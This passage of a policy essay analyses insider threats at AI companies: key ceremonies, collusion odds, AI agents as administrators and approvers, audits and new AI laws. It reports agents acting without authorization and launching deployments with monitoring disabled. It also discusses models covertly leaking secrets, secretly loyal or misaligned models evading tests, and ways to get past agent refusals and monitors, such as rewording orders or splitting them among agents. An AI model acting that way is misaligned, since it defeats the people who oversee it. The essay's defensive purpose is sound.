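Whoever splits the secret into pieces knows it, and combining the pieces exposes it again. Shamir's design uses a device that rebuilds the signing key for each cheque and then destroys it, so users have to trust that the key is actually destroyed.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. A security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The signatures form a chain that starts with one key, the root key-signing key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, is responsible for this key through a body called PTI. Someone who stole the key could use it to help forge answers for almost any domain protected by DNSSEC.

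The root key signs working keys, which sign the daily data. Verisign holds the working keys and sends ICANN a signing request a month or two before each ceremony, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). There are usually four ceremonies a year, and a typical one, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, signs the working keys for a three-month period.

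The root key is kept in tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. A device can destroy the key if it detects tampering, as APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains. To activate one, three of seven outside volunteers, called crypto officers, must each provide a smart card. Each of the two sites has its own seven officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires that enough officers stay present for as long as the device is active. The policy is public and sets the PIN on every smart card to 11223344, so the protection depends on who can physically reach the cards.

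The cards are in separate deposit boxes inside a safe, in a cage inside a secured room. Internet Society's *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017) reports that different groups control access at each stage. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, opening each box takes two keys, one held by a crypto officer and the other by the ceremony administrator. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also has separate roles for safe controllers, a system administrator, and internal and external witnesses.

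A different group of seven volunteers protects the backups. Each holds a piece of the key that encrypts them, and any five can rebuild it with a threshold scheme like Shamir's. Once a year, each must prove they still have their piece. Recovery has a higher threshold than routine signing, which makes sense because it happens rarely and can wait longer.

The policy requires both groups of volunteers to come from separate organisations unaffiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names every volunteer. The seven crypto officers at the eastern site come from seven countries, including Chile, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. ICANN films the ceremonies, and outside auditors attend. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* links to the scripts, audit logs and photographs. In 2017, a participant published a statement that the ceremony had followed its script without exceptions.

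Internet Society (2015) quotes a description of the design as giving conspirators less than a one-in-a-million chance of compromising the key if 5% of participants are dishonest. The crypto officers alone don't provide that much protection. If each has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, at least three of the seven at a site would be dishonest about 0.38% of the time, or once in 266. To meet the target, a compromise must also require about three more dishonest people in particular roles, such as the administrator and the people who control the safes. That lowers the chance to about one in two million. The doors and safes therefore add more protection than the three-of-seven threshold, as long as different people control them.

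The ceremony has weaknesses too. Internet Governance Project's *Who do you trust to sign the root* (2010) reported that the engineer Thierry Moreau questioned how ICANN was recruiting its volunteers. Lamb's *A provisional approach to DNSSEC Root Key Management* (2010) proposed annual terms if the first ceremony succeeded, but four of the current volunteers have served since 2010. Long service builds volunteers' expertise, but also their friendships with the staff they are there to check. The operator's policy committee can approve changes to the rules or deviations from them. The operator must also have emergency procedures for when too few volunteers can attend, and an insider might try to invoke these to avoid the usual threshold.

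One of its emergency measures does not change the threshold. Since April 2020, the policy has let the operator produce extra signatures in advance if it has reason to fear that later ceremonies may not happen. The operator keeps these signatures in secure storage until they are due. Similarly, an AI company could approve a few specific repairs before a holiday.

A company that reads its weights every day couldn't hold a ceremony for each read. The root-key operator allows itself up to 30 days to arrange one. But a ceremony would suit a few rare actions that affect everything else, such as creating a new signing key for the identity system or replacing the signatories themselves.

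### Honest people who help anyway

The minimum coalition includes only willing people, but some signatories may help without knowing it. Suppose a dishonest engineer in one department disguises her request as a routine migration, and each signatory she needs from the other two departments has a 20% chance of being fooled. The chance that at least one of the 12 signatories is dishonest is 11.4%, and the chance of fooling both of the others is 4%. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.45%, roughly 75 times the risk from three independently willing people. The company should therefore record, for each route, how many people must know what they are doing and how many need only make a mistake.

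Signatories catch more deceptions if they check the original evidence instead of the requester's summary. They should also decide before seeing one another's answers. Otherwise, later signatories may approve because earlier ones did. Adding an AI agent as a signatory doesn't increase the number of people who must collude if one of the other signatories can change its instructions.

Friendship has a similar effect on willingness. If two signatories each have a 1% chance of being willing and don't influence each other, both are willing once in 10,000 cases. If they are friends, and each has a 30% chance of being willing when the other is, both are willing 30 times as often. Friends can also raise the subject with less risk of being reported. The company can avoid choosing a couple, or two people who previously founded a business together, for the same set of signatures.

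The effect of shared equity depends on the harm. Employees who own shares would lose money if a thief sold the weights to a competitor, so equity probably makes them less willing to help steal them. But it may make them more willing to hide a security failure before a share sale, or to tolerate secret use of a model that could give the company a large advantage. In those cases, if a rule requires signatures from three shareholders, all three have the same reason to sign.

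Someone with power over a signatory's job can influence her decisions without giving an explicit order. If she expects her contract to end in December, she may approve a doubtful request in November. An executive can also dismiss people who refuse and appoint replacements until each department has someone compliant. Giving the board control of appointments prevents this only if vacancies stay open until the board fills them.

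### Choosing people whose interests differ

Shamir recommended threshold schemes for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". Three employees from different departments may fit that description less well than an organisation chart suggests. *Beyond Separation of Duty* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2005) proposed a formal language for policies that specify more than the number of people in a team. The company needs such a policy because the pressures its signatories share matter as well as their number.

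For each pressure, the company can list every signatory that pressure could reach. If those people could complete the forbidden action together, the company should replace at least one of them.

| Source of pressure | Whom it reaches | How to stop it reaching a full set |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's orders | Everyone she can dismiss or promote | Have the board appoint and remove some signatories |
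| The company's share price | Everyone who owns shares | Pay some signatories a fixed fee |
| Friendship or family ties | Any pair of signatories | Have signatories declare close ties and assign them to requests at random |
| A government's demands | Everyone in its territory | Choose some signatories from another country, if security rules allow it |

Suppose the company replaces the four security signatories with four outsiders whom the board appoints and the executive can't dismiss. Her orders now work only if at least one outsider is also willing, and the chance of that is about 3.9%. The total risk falls from 0.51% to 0.026%, roughly a twentyfold reduction, although the minimum coalition is still three people.

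Outsiders know less about the company's systems, so they are easier to mislead. If the executive had a 20% chance of fooling an outsider with a false explanation, the risk from her orders alone would rise from 0.02% to about 0.12%. The outsiders therefore need a technical adviser who doesn't report to her, enough time to ask questions, and the right to refuse a request they don't understand, even when everyone inside the company says it is routine.

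## What changes when AI agents do the administration

The counts so far are based on people doing the administrators' jobs. AI agents can now do some of that work. These are programs built on AI models that can carry out a task in many steps once someone has described the goal. Someone still has to instruct the agents, but that person may not need anyone else.

### Colleagues who are no longer there

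Suppose an executive wants to secretly run a model without guardrails on the company's machines. A storage engineer has to copy the weights, an infrastructure engineer has to reserve the machines, and someone in security has to exempt them from monitoring. Any of the three can refuse. If agents do all three jobs and follow her instructions, she no longer needs anyone else's cooperation.

The minimum coalition also leaves out people who take no part in the scheme but might notice it. Suppose 20 colleagues see some trace of it, such as a bill for machines that no project uses, and each has a 5% chance of recognising and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 64%, but with only two colleagues it falls to about 10%. A company that keeps its two-person rule but automates the work around it could therefore make the scheme much easier to hide.

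Forethought describes an extreme version, in which a chief executive directs an AI workforce to train a secret loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. A milder version requires only that the company employ fewer people. The Decoder summarises an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

But every administrator who leaves is also one fewer potential thief, and a government agency has already cut its administrators for that reason.

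### What the NSA did after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about its surveillance programmes. That August the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference that the agency was "reducing our system administrators by about 90 percent", according to Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013). ITPro's *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators* gives the cut as 900 of about 1,000 people. Alexander argued that machines were probably better at transferring data and securing networks, and that automation would make the networks easier to defend. He was also considering requiring two people to be present for access to certain data, according to a French version of a Reuters story on Theatrum Belli.

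Dark Reading's *NSA Cuts 90% Of System Admin Jobs* (2013) noted that some experts doubted the cut was the answer. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013) objected that the agency normally used two or more people so that they could watch each other, and would now have no one watching. Another commenter thought that moving data shouldn't require an administrator, and that a system with suitable checks would do it more consistently.

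The NSA drew up 40 measures against insiders, and Congress had the Defense Department's inspector general check some of them. The resulting audit, DOD Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), covered seven measures on privileged access. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had fully or partly implemented four of them. One was a two-person rule, which SC Magazine says covered data centres and machine rooms. But Government Executive (2017) reports that the agency had no detailed plan for the work, some server racks weren't secure, and some high-level administrators' logins didn't require a second step.

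FCW reports that the NSA cut the number of administrators. Federal Times reports that the agency failed to reduce the number of privileged users, and quotes the auditors' conclusion that the reforms "did not fully meet the intent of decreasing the risk of insider threats". Both reports can be true, because people who aren't called administrators can hold privileged access. A company that replaces administrators with agents could also end up with fewer administrators but no fewer privileged users if it counts jobs instead of accounts.

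Alexander was also talking about conventional automation. A program that transfers files does the same thing every time unless someone changes its code, whereas an agent accepts new instructions in ordinary language. Replacing an administrator with a fixed program, as Google's Zero Touch Prod does for many commands, can remove a power from everyone, but replacing her with an agent gives that power to whoever instructs the agent.

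### When fewer people make a company safer

Whether a company gains from having fewer administrators depends on what each of them could already do alone. Suppose, again using invented figures, that each member of staff has the same 1% chance as before of being willing to steal the weights, and that the chief executive has a 2% chance of wanting a secret copy. Each person she asks for help has a 50% chance of refusing, but agents always obey her.

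| Arrangement | Risk from staff acting on their own | Risk from the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 12 administrators can copy the weights | 11.4% | 1% |
| Agents replace ten of the 12, and the other two keep their powers | 2% | 2% |
| One of four people in each of three departments must sign | 0.006% | 0.25% |
| Agents sign for all three departments | Close to zero | 2% |

When people do the administration, the chief executive asks one administrator at the first company, or one person in each department at the company that requires three signatures. Automation makes the first company much safer overall, even though its chief executive becomes more dangerous. The second company had already dealt with rogue staff, so automation mostly removes people who might have refused the chief executive, and total risk rises about eightfold.

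A company should therefore fix its shortcuts before it counts a smaller staff as a security improvement. If it automates first, the drop in risk from staff can hide the rise in risk from its leaders.

### How much AI companies have handed over

The fullest public account of this delegation is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. The report divides research and development into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. It finds that companies have handed AI most of the work and a growing part of the reviewing, but much less of the decision-making. The evidence comes largely from the companies' own disclosures, which use different measures.

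Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November. At OpenAI, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day a human researcher worked. Claude also "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any work Anthropic measured.

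About 30,000 agents were working at a time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Other software then sorts these, and people see about 50 of them.

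People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, which Pistillo and colleagues calculate is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The low share isn't alarming in itself, because most agent activity is presumably harmless and a good filter would discard it. But Anthropic had not extensively evaluated the steps in which software summarises transcripts and people review them, so nobody outside can tell how much the filter misses. Reviewers also have little capacity. At 50 a week, they would take almost two years to clear 5,000 flags that needed a human reader, though they would presumably work faster if an incident produced that many.

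People still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Most of them are senior, including chief executives, chief scientists, the officers responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, and safety committees. This is reassuring for anyone worried about agents acting alone, but less so for anyone worried about a chief executive, who keeps her authority while automation takes over work from the engineers who might check her.

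### Thinner evidence about infrastructure

These figures describe research and coding. They don't include the number that would matter most here, which is how many agents can reset a login, grant a permission or restart a server. Some of the code Claude writes is probably infrastructure code. If a company keeps its access policy as reviewed code, an agent that writes code may also draft the policy, but a person may still have to approve it.

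Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that Anthropic has replaced GitHub with Scion, an internal system that a small team built in five months. Whoever administers such a system has considerable power over the company's rules, whether or not agents help run it.

There are some signs that agents can affect operations. Pistillo and colleagues quote METR, which measures what AI systems can do, as judging that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small deployments without permission. During 2026, agents from all the leading AI companies acted without authorization, and some at OpenAI launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Launching a deployment is an operations power, so the agents that did so either held that power or found a way to get it.

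Pistillo and colleagues raise the possibility that slow human reviews could also push companies to let agents stop jobs or withdraw access on their own, but they don't present this as something companies have announced. An agent that can suspend a suspicious account within seconds would be useful, as long as it can't also stop safety tests or monitoring.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US military already formally allows agents created by defence personnel to work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Most of the rules the paper examines define an insider as "a person" or as personnel, so a programme that follows those definitions may not cover an agent with the same access as a human insider.

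### Identities and permissions

A company should give each agent its own identity, with just-in-time permissions. Letting an agent use the login of the person who started it is easier, but then the log won't show which of them took an action, and the agent will hold every permission that person has. The agent should also never be able to do more than the person instructing it. Otherwise an engineer could get an agent with broader permissions to do something she isn't allowed to do, much as Priya used the pipeline's service account to make herself a super-administrator.

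Agents can also combine their permissions. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring what a group of agents can do if they coordinate. When calculating the minimum coalition, the company can count a person and all the agents they can instruct as one member. For example, someone who can instruct both an agent that can edit the access policy and an agent that can approve edits can change the policy alone.

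People can't review every permission request. If 30,000 agents each made one request a day and each check took three minutes, the checks would occupy about 190 people full time. Fixed rules have to decide nearly all requests, so the company needs to choose carefully which few go to a person.

Permissions are the strongest of these controls against a leader who directs the agents' training, because they don't depend on what an agent is willing to do. If the storage service blocks an agent's request, retraining the agent to be more obedient won't unblock it. But the retraining might help the agent find a flaw in the storage service, and someone must still keep the leader from editing the permissions.

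### Instructions, training and monitors

The map of control should show an arrow to each agent from anyone who can change its instructions, and arrows from the agent to everything it can administer. The company should therefore review changes to an administrative agent's instructions as strictly as changes to the access policy. The Grok incidents showed that a written review process does little if one employee can bypass it.

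A map of who controls the agent also needs to include training, because someone who can retrain the agent can change how it responds to the same instructions and permissions. If the agent belongs to the control plane, so do the researchers who produce its training data, the people who can overwrite its weights, and any executive who can direct them, even though most of these people would not appear on a list of system administrators.

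The monitor also has settings that people can change. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of one such safeguard, whose users can change "what categories to block" and which exceptions to make. A leader could add an exception for her project without changing the agent. Exceptions to monitoring should require consent from someone outside her reporting line.

To limit the power of an insider who controls training, a company could fix the version of the model that does administrative work and require several signatures to replace it. That doesn't help if the approved version is already secretly loyal to her. Using a model from another developer avoids that problem, since she doesn't control its training. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, for a similar reason. But using another developer's model has serious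 drawbacks for an AI company. If a competitor hosts the agent, the competitor may learn how the company's defences work. The company could run another developer's published model on its own machines, but that model may be less capable, and the insider might still find someone who can retrain the local copy.

### Can an agent be the second approver?

An agent can read every line of a long command at any hour, and its reviews don't become less careful after 200 harmless requests. No human team could screen a billion decisions a month. But if the requester controls the agent, its approval adds nobody to the minimum coalition. The agent may also miss the same things as the agent whose work it checks, especially if both run on the same model. If each misses 10% of bad requests, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss exactly the same ones.

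The company can let the agent block a request without letting its approval replace a person's. If the rule requires two people to agree and the agent not to object, a leader who retrains the agent to accept everything removes the extra check but still needs two people. If the rule requires one person and one agent, the same retraining leaves her needing only one person, who might be herself. Anyone who can overrule the agent's objections can also bypass its check, so the company should log each overruling where that person can't alter it.

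Human approvers can lose their independence even if they still have a vote. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agent influenced them, because they might sometimes have chosen that option anyway, but it is a good reason to worry about approvers who see only an agent's summary. A leader who controls that agent could get approvers to sign a request they have misunderstood. Approvers need to see the original evidence, and the company should include some deliberately flawed agent proposals in its seeded tests.

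### Agents that refuse or report orders

Forethought recommends training the AI systems that do research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. An agent trained this way has some advantages over an employee. It has no salary or visa to lose, and testers can give it thousands of improper orders before it starts work.

The same features also have disadvantages. In the earlier example, where each of three people was as likely to refuse as to sign, the executive got all three signatures 12.5% of the time. Three copies of one model will tend to give the same answer, so her chance could be close to 50%. She can also reword the order and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, at least one of 60 attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. An engineer would remember the first request, but a newly started agent may have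 no record of it. Refusals therefore have to go into a log that later agents check.

An executive can also split an improper order among several agents so that each part looks proper. One agent might be told to copy files for a backup, another to reserve machines for a speed test, and a third to pause alerts during maintenance. Human engineers can be deceived this way too, but they may discover it by discussing their tasks with each other.

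Someone who directs an AI system's training may not need to deceive anyone to get a secret loyalty inserted. In a scenario from Forethought, a company trains a system to replace senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will therefore insert a secret loyalty on request if doing so is legal. This could become dangerous later even if management isn't planning any misuse at the time.

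Tests by several independent groups would make it harder, but not impossible, to remove the refusals unnoticed. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models such as Hacker-Opus, which researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, meaning to have goals other than those developers normally intend. A leader could try to produce a model that the tests also fail to distinguish, or let the testers examine one version and use another. Refusals are therefore a useful safeguard against engineers and opportunistic managers, but a company shouldn't count the AI as one of the people in the minimum coalition.

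Reporting by AI agents can also conflict with protecting secrets. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, by the same Apollo team, lists whistleblowing by AI models among the harms to prevent, since a model could leak secrets while believing it was doing right. The paper defines this whistleblowing as *covert*, meaning that it happens without the developer's or user's knowledge. A company can therefore avoid most of the conflict by approving a reporting channel in advance, for example to a person appointed by the board. Limiting the channel to a few kinds of order also keeps the volume manageable, since even one false alarm per million decisions would produce about 1,000 reports a month at Anthropic's scale. A report should lead to an investigation but not count as proof, and the leader mustn't be able to filter the channel.

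Employees can leave and speak publicly, which a company may never permit an agent to do. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, later resigned and criticised its safety culture, according to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. These resignations show that outsiders can learn about a problem from people no one authorized to report it, though they don't show that employees would stop an improper order.

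### Actions that need a minimum number of people

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies publish a list of decisions that agents may never authorize. Their examples include starting an expensive training run, deploying a model and weakening oversight of agents. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but has not said which. To limit its administrators and leaders, a company could start with these actions:

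- giving anyone new access to model weights
- running a guardrail-free model
- changing logs, monitoring or the exceptions to either
- replacing an administrative agent's model, or changing its instructions or permissions
- using an emergency account that can grant access
- changing this list.

Requiring a human's approval is too weak a rule for anything on the list, because the chief executive could give that approval herself. The list should require a specific number of approvers, such as three, including at least one she can't dismiss. The rule should also apply to people who tell an agent to act, or she could get around it by delegating to an agent.

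The system has to distinguish a person from an agent. A password can't do this, since an agent can type one. A hardware key that requires a touch is better, but an agent that controls the signatory's laptop could show her a harmless request while sending a different one for her signature. For the most sensitive actions, she should read and approve the request on a separate device that no agent can control.

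A change in the agents' training is less likely to undermine this rule than their willingness to refuse, provided that the systems holding the weights and logs enforce the rule. The rule also requires enough competent people. If a company keeps three signatories but no engineers, only the agents that made a request can explain it to them. And if those agents run on the company's own cluster, they can't repair the cluster when it fails. The company should therefore keep engineers who can run its identity system, storage and logs by hand, and have them practise with the agents switched off.

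## Checking whether an audit covers the company's leadership

Outsiders can't test a company's two-person rule or inspect its safes, so they usually have to rely on an auditor's report. Technology companies commonly show their customers two kinds of security audit, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. Even an accurate report of either kind can fail to show whether the chief executive could obtain a copy of the model weights. Whether it covers that question depends mostly on what the auditor agreed to examine.

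### Reading a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body for accountants, designed SOC 2 for companies that provide services to other organisations. The company's management describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls meet published criteria. It then hires an accounting firm to give an opinion on those claims. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so it is much better evidence of daily practice.

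Management defines the system that the audit covers, usually as the product customers buy, because customers are the ones asking for the report. The research cluster that holds unreleased weights may then be out of scope, along with the people who administer it. The cloud provider may be out of scope too. Under the carve-out method, the report names the provider and lists the controls it is supposed to have, but the auditor doesn't test them.

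Under the criteria on access, the auditor checks whether the company grants, changes and removes permissions according to people's roles, and whether it considers least privilege and segregation of duties (the accountants' term for separation of duties). The auditor judges this against commitments the company has made, mostly to its customers, so a company is unlikely to fail for not restraining its chief executive if it never promised to.

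A Type 2 report includes a table listing each control, how the auditor tested it and the result. A typical control requires a manager to approve privileged access before it is granted. To test this, the auditor picks a sample of the year's grants and looks for the approvals. Sampling works well for finding a sloppy process, because sloppiness shows up in many grants, but it is poor at finding a few improper grants. Suppose a company made 5,000 grants in a year and an executive improperly ordered three of them. A random sample of 25 would include at least one of the three about 1.5% of the time, and a sample of 500 would do so about 27% of the time.

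An improper grant in the auditor's sample may still have a valid approval. A permission that an administrator wrote directly into the cloud system may be missing from the list the auditor sampled from. A reader should therefore check whether that list came from the approval service or from the storage that holds the weights.

### Reading an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company hires a certification body, which audits it in full every three years and makes shorter visits in between. The certificate is usually a page or two long and contains no test results. The most informative line is the scope, which the company writes. A scope of "Development and operation of the customer platform", for example, would probably leave out research.

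The standard lists 93 controls, including ones on segregation of duties and privileged access rights. The company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. A reader should ask for this statement and, if possible, the risk assessment behind it. If the assessment leaves out the risk of a dishonest executive, the auditor can confirm that the company handles its listed risks properly without examining that one.

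### Are leaders treated as a risk?

SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 both treat top management mainly as the owner of the controls. In SOC 2, management writes the description and signs the assertion. ISO/IEC 27001 requires top management to set the security policy, assign responsibilities and review how well the security management system works. This arrangement makes sense if the main danger is that leaders neglect security, but it is weak if a leader is the danger, because she helps decide what the auditor will examine.

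But the schemes do have provisions that address the problem. One SOC 2 criterion calls for a board that is independent of management and oversees internal control, and another calls for the company to consider the potential for fraud when it assesses risks. ISO/IEC 27001 requires internal auditors to be impartial, and its companion guidance recommends that even privileged users be unable to delete logs of their own activity. The guidance also recommends that companies consider collusion when they divide duties.

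An auditor could use any of these provisions to examine executives closely. But neither scheme requires the auditor to start by assuming that executives might override the controls, and a company can satisfy the criterion on fraud by considering only theft by junior staff. A clean report is therefore weak evidence about executives unless the tests it describes cover them.

### What financial auditors assume about every company

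Auditors of company accounts must consider the risk that managers will override controls. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, says this risk exists in every company, however honest its managers seem, and requires auditors to treat it as significant. In the United States, AS 2110 requires auditors to include override among the fraud risks they identify, and AS 2401 sets out how they must respond. The standards require this because managers can manipulate records directly, even when controls prevent their staff from doing so.

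The auditor therefore has to perform certain tests even after finding good controls. These include examining unusual accounting entries, checking management's estimates for bias and asking whether large, unusual transactions had a genuine business purpose. Each test has a fairly direct equivalent in access control.

| What the financial auditor examines | Equivalent for access control | Example that needs an explanation |
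|---|---|---|
| Entries by people who rarely make them, or with little explanation | Unusual grants | An executive's assistant adds someone to the group that can read weights |
| Large transactions outside normal business | Exceptions ordered from above | A vice-president exempts a project from monitoring, and nobody else can say what the project does |
| Entries at the end of a reporting period | Changes just before a review | An exemption disappears a week before the auditor arrives and returns a week after she leaves |
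| Estimates, compared with what happened later | Judgements about risk | Management has described the same exception as temporary for three years |

Under the financial standards, auditors should also ask staff about unusual activity and vary their tests so that managers can't predict them. Both practices matter even more for access control, because a spoken order may leave no trace except an engineer's properly approved request, and the auditor has to ask the engineer where the request came from.

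Selecting the unusual cases also solves much of the sampling problem. If only 80 of the 5,000 grants have a warning sign, the auditor can check all 80. An executive who knows the warning signs can avoid them, so the auditor should still add some random cases and keep part of the selection method secret.

These tests don't catch every fraud, and financial auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Auditing an AI company's accounts also doesn't protect its models in the same way. The financial auditor looks for managers overriding controls in ways that could distort the accounts, and a secret copy of the model weights might not affect the accounts.

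### The European code and California's law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, is more explicit about insiders than any other current AI instrument. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that companies "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage by the models. The code binds only its signatories, though other companies must still show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's duties on these models were due to begin in August 2026.

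METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to satisfy the code. Its hypothetical developer promises to limit "unmonitored internal access to model weights", which could cover access by executives as well as engineers. The security measures apply only to models at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. The four risks the developer must always analyse are cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An earlier version of the framework lists concentration of power only as an example of another risk to consider. A company could therefore follow this framework without considering whether its leaders might use a model to seize power.

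California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, covers how they secure unreleased weights and govern internal use of their models. The law's wording on weights refers to "internal or external parties", which includes insiders but doesn't distinguish administrators from other employees. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for the framework. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* adds that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, but the final law does not.

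Anthropic published a framework to comply with SB 53. Its announcement mentions protecting model weights but does not mention insiders, administrators or executives. The full framework may still cover them, but the omission suggests that they were not what the company most wanted to tell the public about.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, deal more with who checks AI companies than with which people inside a company the checkers must examine. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. As of July 2026, neither had created a general duty to be audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reported that month that California and New York did not require independent audits.

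### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to have an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law otherwise generally follows those of California and New York.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the company wrote. If the framework lets the chief executive approve her own access, the auditor could find full compliance. But the act also requires "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls", and an auditor could reasonably test for management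 override as part of that assessment.

The only senior people mentioned in that passage are those responsible for implementing the controls, and the auditor must assess their "designation and empowerment". This requirement addresses the risk that these officers have too little authority. An auditor who is worried about leaders also has to ask whether they have too much.

Two of the law's definitions also leave gaps. The law counts a cyberattack by a model as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". An executive who directs the attack provides that oversight, so the attack would probably fall outside this part of the definition, though a model's help with a biological weapon would still count. The law also counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so a company could discover that an executive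 had secretly copied a model and not have to report it under that provision.

The company must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require her to read them on its premises without taking notes. The company publishes a redacted version of her report and also sends a redacted copy to the state. The public may therefore learn that an auditor examined privileged access, but not what she found.

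Davis Wright Tremaine also describes a new anonymous channel for employees, with quarterly summaries for officers and directors. The summaries are useful for most reports, but a summary of a complaint about the chief executive shouldn't go to the chief executive. Some employees can also use a state hotline.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. The first is to control what models do, for example by ensuring that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commitment doesn't mention the people who run the models.

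The other commitments are an internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". A company's leaders largely decide what the controls are intended to do, so a monitoring system that excludes the chief executive's user account could meet this test. The board committee is more promising because it receives the auditors' reports and must ensure that the company fixes any problems. An auditor who finds that an executive has bypassed a control can then report it to someone other than that executive.

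Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord, which is voluntary, doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), published on 26 October, still described it as corporate self-policing. A new federal task force was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, which may or may not lead to firmer rules.

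| Instrument | People to guard against | How it treats senior people | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Insiders | As responsible for managing risk | Evaluations of models, with exemptions |
| California SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | Not as a separate risk | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Internal or external parties" | As officers who need enough authority | Required every year from 2028 |
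| White House accord | None named, since it concerns models | As a board committee that receives reports | Promised, but voluntary |

### Reporting insider risk to regulators

Delaney and colleagues' proposal is more specific than any of these rules. Their guide covers companies' reports on the risks of using their own models internally, and it has a separate section on insider threats. For each threat, the company would provide evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

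An insider's means are the harmful things a model could help them do that public models could not. Evidence about motive includes background checks for high-risk roles, violations of security rules and the number of people flagged as a concern. Evidence about opportunity is the most useful for judging access controls. Companies would report roughly how many employees and contractors can query a model, retrain it or reach its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. They would also describe their monitoring and any requirement for several people to approve sensitive actions, and report the results of security tests that simulate an insider.

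The guide recommends putting all this in a confidential annex for regulators, since a description of the defences could help someone get around them. It also recommends that companies present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they leave out. If a change undermines the company's case that a model is safe to use internally, the company would update its report within 14 days. Delaney and colleagues say the proposals on insiders go beyond current industry practice, so most companies presumably don't yet report this much.

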